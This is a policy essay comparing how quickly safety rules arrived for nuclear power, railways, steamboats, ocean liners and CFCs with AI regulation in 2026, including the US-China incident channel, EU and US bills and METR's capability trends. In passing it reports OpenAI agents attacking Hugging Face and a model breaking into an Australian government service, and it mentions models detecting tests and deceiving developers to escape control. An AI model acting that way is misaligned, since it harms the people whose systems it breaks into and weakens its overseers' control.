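On 26 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. It took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports to Moscow by commercial telegram, which a bicycle messenger collected. Two days after sending the letter, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles and had his message read on Moscow radio to save time.

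The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and the link began working on 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. The memorandum specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the coding equipment. Each government also promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

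The hotline proved useful even though it did not oblige anyone to send a message or tell the truth. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

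### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

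Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got the warning.

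That December, the American companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to find such problems and tell every plant about them. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

INPO's main method is peer review. About every two years, a team of roughly 20, including engineers on loan from other operators, spends two weeks at a plant. They watch the staff at work, test control-room crews on a simulator and look through maintenance records. They then tell the chief executive what needs fixing and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The reports stay confidential, so staff have less reason to hide mistakes, but the public can't check how strict INPO is.

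In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president presented the plants' ratings at a yearly meeting of chief executives. The head of a badly run plant had to face his peers, who knew they could lose their own plants if his had an accident.

### Why the operators accepted each other's inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily shut the other reactors from the same manufacturer and stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. The plant's owner nearly went bankrupt, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Every operator could see that a second accident might close the whole industry, including its own plants, however well it ran them.

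They also had little to lose by sharing safety information. Most American electricity companies at the time had a local monopoly, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio.

INPO also had outside support. The operators' mutual insurance company required INPO membership and considered its ratings when setting premiums. The regulator had inspectors at every plant and could shut a plant down.

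The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed that this support was necessary. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the company changed little until the regulator shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the two top executives left.

American reactors became more reliable. The average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. Stricter regulation probably helped, as did the money companies lost whenever a reactor stopped. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither the regulator nor INPO, the industry's peer-review body, had noticed it.

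### Two quick treaties and a slow one

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish power station, and Swedish scientists worked out that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

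Government experts met in Vienna in July and drafted two conventions in four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first requires a government to notify the IAEA and affected countries at once if a nuclear accident releases radiation that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The second sets out how countries ask for and offer help, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

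The experts could work quickly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985. The duties were also light, since a government had to send a notice only if it had an accident, which others would probably discover anyway.

But governments don't always admit an accident after other countries detect it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that processes used nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and other countries had no way to force an answer under the notification convention.

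Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it came into force in October 1996. Its purpose was to make reactors safer, which neither of the other two conventions did. It requires members to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years, members report on the safety of their power stations and answer questions from other members.

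Governments took so long because they considered reactor safety their own business and feared rules that would force them to close plants. The convention does say a country should shut a plant it can't make safe, but the country may first consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects of closing it. Chernobyl's remaining reactors kept producing electricity, and Ukraine closed the last one in December 2000.

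### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States settled who would pay for a nuclear accident before it had a commercial nuclear industry. In 1957 companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. A government study that March estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. After a reactor accident, the government would add up to $500 million to the insurers' $60 million, and the reactor's owner would owe nothing beyond that. The total was 8 per cent of the damage in the worst case in WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study of reactor accidents, so victims of a very bad accident would have borne most of the loss unless Congress voted more money. Critics have called the cap a subsidy ever since.

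The Price-Anderson Act passed before an accident because the industry wanted it. Companies that resist a safety device may welcome a rule that lets them start building. The law also helped victims. Insurers were paying living costs within days to families who left the area around Three Mile Island.

A 1975 amendment replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If an accident at any reactor costs more than its own insurance covers, every reactor's owner has to contribute. Today each reactor has $500 million of insurance, and its owner could owe about $166 million after an accident somewhere else. With about 95 reactors, roughly $16 billion is available for an accident (95 × $166 million + $500 million). American operators therefore already had a financial interest in each other's safety when they founded INPO, although the contribution was then only $5 million per reactor.

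### Why some rules came quickly

The hotline and the two 1986 conventions, on notification and assistance, were narrow, required little of the countries that joined them, and built on earlier work. Both superpowers had included faster communication in their disarmament proposals before the Cuban crisis. The Convention on Nuclear Safety affected how countries designed and ran their power stations, and it took almost twenty times as long as the 1986 conventions.

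INPO fits this pattern less well. Its reviewers examine almost everything a plant does, and following their advice can be expensive, yet the operators created it in nine months. They could act that quickly because they needed no foreign government's consent and controlled the new body themselves. They also feared that their own government would impose something worse.

Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially four that people remember because something came of them. After other scares, very little changed:

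- In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals and contaminated thousands of square miles. The government kept it secret until 1989, so it led to no international rules at all.
- In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the warning never reached the radar crews. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on launches. It never opened.
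- After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Switzerland proposed stronger design requirements in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The United States and others opposed the change, and in 2015 members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

Secrecy kept the first scare from having any effect, and the false alarm in 1995 ended before the public knew about it. But Fukushima was widely known, and governments still would not accept a binding rule on plant design. A large AI accident might therefore lead to a warning system within months but no change for years in how companies build their models.

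### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a warning system of this kind on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The announcement came 11 weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), followed weeks of calls by prominent people for stricter AI rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the system to the Cold War "red telephone".

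The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council described the same agreement but called the talks an AI dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it.

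The governments also disagree about where their dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

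The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. According to Stan, American negotiators had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House announcement does not define them. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

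It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place by November as planned. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the dialogue, said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

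Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that AI needed at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should not start major military action without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, but neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

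The AI channel is narrow and cheap, and judging by the nuclear record, rivals can reach that kind of agreement quickly. Its public terms don't even specify who answers, whereas the 1963 memorandum specified the cable route and the coding machines. The governments may have agreed on more in private.

The notification convention of 1986 is probably a better model for the channel than the hotline. Leaders used the hotline for messages they wanted to send, whereas an AI alert would often mean admitting to a rival that a company had lost control of its model. The trigger would need to be as definite as radiation crossing a border. It could cover any frontier model that breaks into computers abroad without its developer's approval, and any theft of a frontier model's weights. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics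 service during training and evaluation. If Australia had been covered by a similar agreement, the American government would have had to tell it.

Even a clear trigger would leave two problems. First, the Soviet Union owned the reactor at Chernobyl, but the first people to know about an AI incident usually work for a private company. The American government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so the channel needs a domestic law requiring companies to report incidents quickly. Second, radiation revealed the Chernobyl accident within two days, but the victim of an AI attack may never learn which country's model was responsible, so governments would be more tempted to stay silent.

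### Do AI companies share a common fate?

If governments are slow, AI companies could try to copy INPO. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies increasingly see themselves as "hostages of one another" and could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. Bhardwaj still considers government rules essential, but says the companies could act sooner, before they lose their credibility and end up in court over an accident.

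AI companies are hostages to one another in two senses, which have opposite effects on how careful they are. Bhardwaj points out that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and may see a dangerous release as permission. This pressure makes every company less careful. Reactor operators were hostages in the other sense, because an accident at one plant could close all the others, which gave each operator a reason to make its rivals more careful.

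This second kind of dependence is weak among AI companies. A disaster might well turn the public against all of them, but so far a company whose model misbehaves has mostly faced the consequences alone, and its competitors may even gain customers. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator shut down similar reactors, but no regulator shut down other companies' models after the attack on Hugging Face.

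AI companies also compete much harder than electricity monopolies did. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see research very valuable to OpenAI. A presidential commission raised a similar problem for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. It recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, but warned that oil companies competed more fiercely than nuclear operators and had more technology to protect. It also advised against putting the institute inside the industry's main lobbying group, but the companies put it there.

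AI companies could protect their secrets by using independent reviewers instead of competitors' staff, as Anthropic has done with METR. The regulator and the insurer are harder to replace. If an AI version of INPO found a company as badly run as the Peach Bottom plant, it would have no regulator or insurer to turn to.

Congress could create some of the missing common interest with a liability pool like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose each of five frontier companies owed up to $20 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them. The four not at fault could lose $80 billion between them, so each company would have a strong reason to insist on seeing how the others test their models. The companies would also need a way to act on what they saw, such as requiring higher contributions from a company with poor reviews. Otherwise the pool would mainly let a reckless company share its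 losses with careful ones.

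## How long have safety rules taken in other technologies, and how does AI compare?

Regulatory lag is the time from a chosen starting point to a binding rule, so a figure for it means little unless the starting point is given. Parliament passed the 1889 railway Act 79 days after the Armagh accident, but 47 years after William Cooke published the block system and 64 years after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened.

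### Five dates

Five dates cover most of what people mean when they ask how long a rule took:

- First public use is when people outside the inventor's workshop began to use the technology or live with its effects.
- First mass harm is the first accident of the kind the rule addresses that killed about ten people or more.
- Remedy known is when somebody published or demonstrated a measure that would prevent much of the harm.
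- Binding rule is when a legislature passed the rule or governments signed it. A treaty binds nobody until it takes effect, so the table gives that date too.
- Near-universal compliance is when almost everyone the rule covered was following it.

| Technology and rule | First public use | First mass harm | Remedy known | Binding rule | Near-universal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways: block system | 1825 | 1853 (Straffan) | 1842 | 1889 | 1890s |
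| Nuclear weapons: non-proliferation | 1945 | 1945 | 1958 | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | 1990s, apart from India, Israel and Pakistan |
| American steamboats: boiler inspection | 1807 | 1816 | 1836 | 1838, strengthened in 1852 | 1850s, for passenger boats |
| American trains: automatic couplers and brakes | 1830 | No single disaster, but hundreds of deaths a year by the 1880s | 1873 | 1893 | 1900 |
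| Ocean liners: lifeboats for everyone | 1838 | 1854 (the *Arctic*) | 1854 | Signed 1914; a replacement in force 1933 | 1930s |
| Recombinant DNA: laboratory containment | 1973 | None | 1975 | 1976, for publicly funded research | Late 1970s |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals: production limits | About 1930 | No single disaster | Mid-1970s for spray cans, 1980s for most other uses | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | About 2010 |

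The median lag from a technology's first public use to its first binding rule is 57 years, and the median lag from a workable remedy to that rule is about 12. Some of the dates are judgement calls that affect the length of the lag. The table dates the nuclear remedy to 1958, when Ireland proposed at the United Nations that countries with the bomb should not spread it and that the rest should not acquire it. If the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 already counts as a workable remedy, the nuclear lag is 22 years instead of ten.

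### Five more cases

Boilers on American steamboats had been exploding for more than 20 years when Congress first required inspections in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Owners had argued that the government had no business inspecting private property. Engineers had also disagreed about why boilers burst until the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested some with federal money and published its findings in 1836. But the 1838 Act gave inspectors no standards to apply, and explosions killed hundreds more people before Congress passed a second Act in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Boilers still exploded after that, including those of the *Sultana*, which killed more than 1,000 people on the Mississippi in 1865.

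Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler for railroad cars in 1873, but American railroads tried many incompatible designs, and their trade association settled on Janney's type only in the late 1880s. Coupling cars by hand killed workers one at a time, so no single disaster pushed Congress to act. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, after years of campaigning, much of it by an Iowa farmer, Lorenzo Coffin. It gave the railroads until 1898 to comply, and the federal regulator later extended the deadline to August 1900.

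Shipowners had known about the shortage of lifeboats since at least 1854, when the *Arctic* sank off Newfoundland with boats for fewer than half the people aboard. The remedy was obvious, and cheap compared with the price of a liner. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, so they required no more boats on the 46,000-ton *Titanic* than on a 10,000-ton ship. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. Shipping lines added boats within weeks, and 13 countries agreed on an international convention in January 1914. The First World War kept the convention from taking full effect, and its replacement came into force only in 1933.

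Recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one organism to another, got rules before anyone was known to have been hurt. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed in 1973 that they could put foreign genes into bacteria. The next year leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to match laboratory precautions to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that agreement into guidelines in June 1976. NIH could move quickly because it already funded much of the work and could withdraw the money, but private companies could ignore the guidelines.

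Rules for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, took longer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but producers resisted wider limits while they had no good substitute for other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The first cuts were modest, but the treaty let members tighten them by vote without negotiating a new treaty, and in 1990 members agreed to phase CFCs out.

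### What went with speed

The disasters at Armagh and in the North Atlantic each led to an agreed rule in under two years, and in both cases the remedy already existed. Steamboat explosions were just as visible, but the first law did little until Congress worked out what inspectors should test. So a disaster seems to help most when officials know what to require. A disaster isn't essential, though, because the rules on recombinant DNA came without one and the Antarctic ozone hole had caused no identifiable deaths.

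The small number of CFC producers helped, because DuPont's change of mind alone altered the politics of the whole industry. Existing institutions also helped. NIH had the grants, the Board of Trade had inspectors who had been recommending the same devices for years, and the UN Environment Programme, founded in 1972, brought governments together on ozone. Cost slowed the adoption of couplers, since American railroads had more than a million freight cars to convert.

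We can't tell from seven cases how much each of these things matters, because there are almost as many possible causes as cases, and the causes tend to occur together. These cases, like the nuclear accidents, are also famous partly because rules followed.

Leaded petrol took decades to ban, although the ozone case suggests a ban should have come quickly. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that lead improved petrol. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in October 1924, one company controlled the American supply, and engineers knew that alcohol could do a similar job. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. Lead was cheap and profitable, and most of its harm was invisible in any one person. The case is a reason to doubt that AI laws will come quickly just because there are only a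 few frontier companies.

### AI's clock since November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which gave the general public its first easy access to a frontier model. These are the main legal dates since then:

| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI services take effect | 15 August 2023 | 8 |
| EU AI Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| Its first prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 |
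| Its duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Governor Newsom signs California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 34 |
| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| EU can fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| No federal law on frontier AI safety in the United States | 4 December 2026 | 48 |
| EU rules for most high-risk uses due to apply | 2 December 2027 | 60 |
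| EU rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products due to apply | 2 August 2028 | 68 |

Measured from first public use, AI rules came much faster than rules for railways or steamboats. China had binding rules in under nine months, though they deal largely with what chatbots may say and providers' responsibility for it. The European figure understates how long lawmakers took, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and negotiators later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

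The high-risk rules cover AI in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Most of them were due on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) approved a postponement on 16 June and the Council of the European Union (2026) on 29 June. The law firm Cooley notes that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It delayed most of these rules by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12.

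The same amending law also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament says the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, less than a year after a public scandal in January over sexual images of real people that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced on request. Legislators could see the harm and say exactly what they wanted to forbid without needing a committee to define it, whereas the postponed rules depend on standards that are mostly still unwritten.

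California's SB 53 also requires things that companies can do at once. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047, and it took effect three months later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of agreement among lawmakers on this approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. The approach probably explains much of the speed, since a company that already has a framework has little to add. But it also lets the company decide most of its own commitments.

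### Congress in December 2026

The federal government has moved more slowly and, according to CSIS, actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill came out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the laws in California and New York and finds that the draft would count some incidents that caused no harm, but not cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Counting near misses is sensible, as the Davis-Besse incident before Three Mile Island showed, but leaving out deception is odd after the attack on Hugging Face.

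Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Senate proposals included a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. None of these had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

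*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that had been made by 4 December, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states keep stricter laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards and would leave testing to independent organisations. Obernolte had not signed up to the new version.
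- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use independent testers, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and have them test models before internal use as well as before release. It would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. Officials could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

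SAFE is the only one with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents SAFE as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties and emergency powers. The sponsors moved quickly, publishing an outline on 19 November and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. But a new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

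If the attack on Hugging Face is comparable to the Armagh rail disaster, Congress has already been slower to act than Parliament was. By 4 December, 146 days had passed since the attack. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody died in the attack and Hicks Beach had three proven devices to choose from. The White House can act faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline falls about three months after the companies signed the accord that called for the auditors.

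Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

### How METR measures the pace

One way to judge 18 months is by how much AI models are likely to change in that time. METR, the organisation that sent evaluators to OpenAI and Anthropic, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly software work, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to show how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer.

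The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* is 1, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 7 hours and on 25 per cent of tasks that take a person 81 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is often much less time than a person would need.

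Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour on the older set.

The growth rate seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR has few very long tasks, and it often has to estimate how long a person would take on them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In late November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the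 human times. The rerun showed that a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 per cent. The estimated doubling time could still be off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Some doublings of AI time horizons are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it matters less for the latest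 models, whose horizons are well past that range.

### Weaker on judgement and real work

A more serious limit is that AI may not be improving equally fast at every kind of task. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was mostly in those two fields and might not extend to work that is harder to check.

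METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks, though. On the test-design tasks, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

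*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so on METR's trend real work inside OpenAI would be some 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did. Five months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it covers the work that METR's tasks are supposed to represent, so it is a good reason not to treat a doubling time of 3.6 months as the speed of AI progress in general.

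### Eighteen months is five doublings

If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m* ÷ 3.6) in *m* months. During an 18-month start-up period, it would double five times and grow 32-fold. If a model had a time horizon of 27 hours when the law passed, its successors would have a horizon of about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, when most of the law's rules took effect. During the EU's 16-month postponement, the ability would double 4.4 times and grow about 22-fold.

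The 79 days from Armagh to the 1889 Act would span only 0.7 of a doubling. The three months between Newsom signing SB 53 and the law taking effect are similar. A rule that takes effect this quickly will apply to models much like those lawmakers had in mind.

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time were 10 per cent shorter than METR's, the factor would be 47 instead of 32, and if it were 10 per cent longer, the factor would be 23. Cotra says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If they went back to doubling every seven months, they would double 2.6 times in 18 months and grow about sixfold, which would still be a large change for a law not to account for.

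Railways also grew while Parliament hesitated, but much more slowly. Britain had about 2,200 miles of line when the gauge commissioners counted it in 1845 and about 20,000 miles in 1889, so the network doubled roughly every 14 years. It doubled between three and four times in the 47 years between Cooke's scheme and the law. Track mileage and task length measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a year and a half may be a longer wait for AI than a legislator used to ordinary industries would think.

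AI will not necessarily be 32 times as dangerous in 18 months. Harm depends on what a model can access, how many copies are running, what people ask it to do, and how well others defend themselves. One agent can delete a company's database in seconds, while another may work on a tax return for weeks without endangering anyone. Models that can complete longer tasks also help defenders, who can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Some dangers may hardly change for years and then grow suddenly when models gain a particular ability, such as copying themselves to computers outside their developer's control.

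The doublings are better evidence that rules will go out of date. An evaluator who can check a model's work on a one-day task may have no good way to check five months of work, and a test that is hard for today's models may be easy for next year's. The 1838 steamboat law gave inspectors no useful standards, and Congress took 14 years to replace it. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for AI because its members could tighten the limits as they learned more.

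### Do people or models set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, think that capability is the wrong measure of AI's pace for most purposes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures, settle who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its insurers. Electricity similarly took decades to raise factory output much, because owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors.

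Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they think resilience is the most neglected defence.

Their argument is convincing for the high-risk uses in the EU's postponed rules. Employers and schools do not change how they select people every 3.6 months, so a rule that takes effect in December 2027 can still cover most of the practices it was written for, though it will not help people treated unfairly before then. The argument is much less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, and the companies that would automate it are the quickest to adopt new models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also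 did not have to wait for customers to reorganise, because OpenAI was still testing them.

Legislators could therefore give different duties different starting dates. Companies could begin reporting incidents and giving evaluators access within three months, since several already do some of this. Rules that need new technical standards could take effect once those standards are ready.

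## What makes AI unlike both railways and nuclear technology?

Some objections apply to any comparison between AI and an older technology. AI has far more uses than a reactor, and private companies decide when to release it. Models can detect when somebody is testing them. Nobody has yet seen the worst harm AI might do. People also tend to remember the institutions that worked.

### One technology, many uses

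Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and fission's most important use in world politics is the bomb. A nuclear agency can therefore concentrate on a few kinds of plant and material. AI helps banks assess loans, doctors read scans and armies analyse intelligence, and no single body could know enough about all these fields. AI Frontiers argues that existing institutions cover almost every area where people might use AI, from consumer products to weapons testing. It favours improving those institutions over building a new one on the nuclear model. Its preferred examples are the US Food and Drug Administration and the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications.

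But railways had many uses too. They carried coal, cattle, letters and soldiers, and inspectors did not need to understand the cattle trade because they examined the track, signals and brakes, which every journey depended on. AI rules can also separate the uses from the technology they share. A banking regulator can deal with unfair loan decisions, while another body examines how a developer trains and tests the model behind them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, no banking or medical regulator would have been watching, because the agents were not working for a bank or a hospital.

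Lawmakers have already started to divide the work this way. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries extra risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These provisions apply to a handful of companies, regardless of how their customers use the models.

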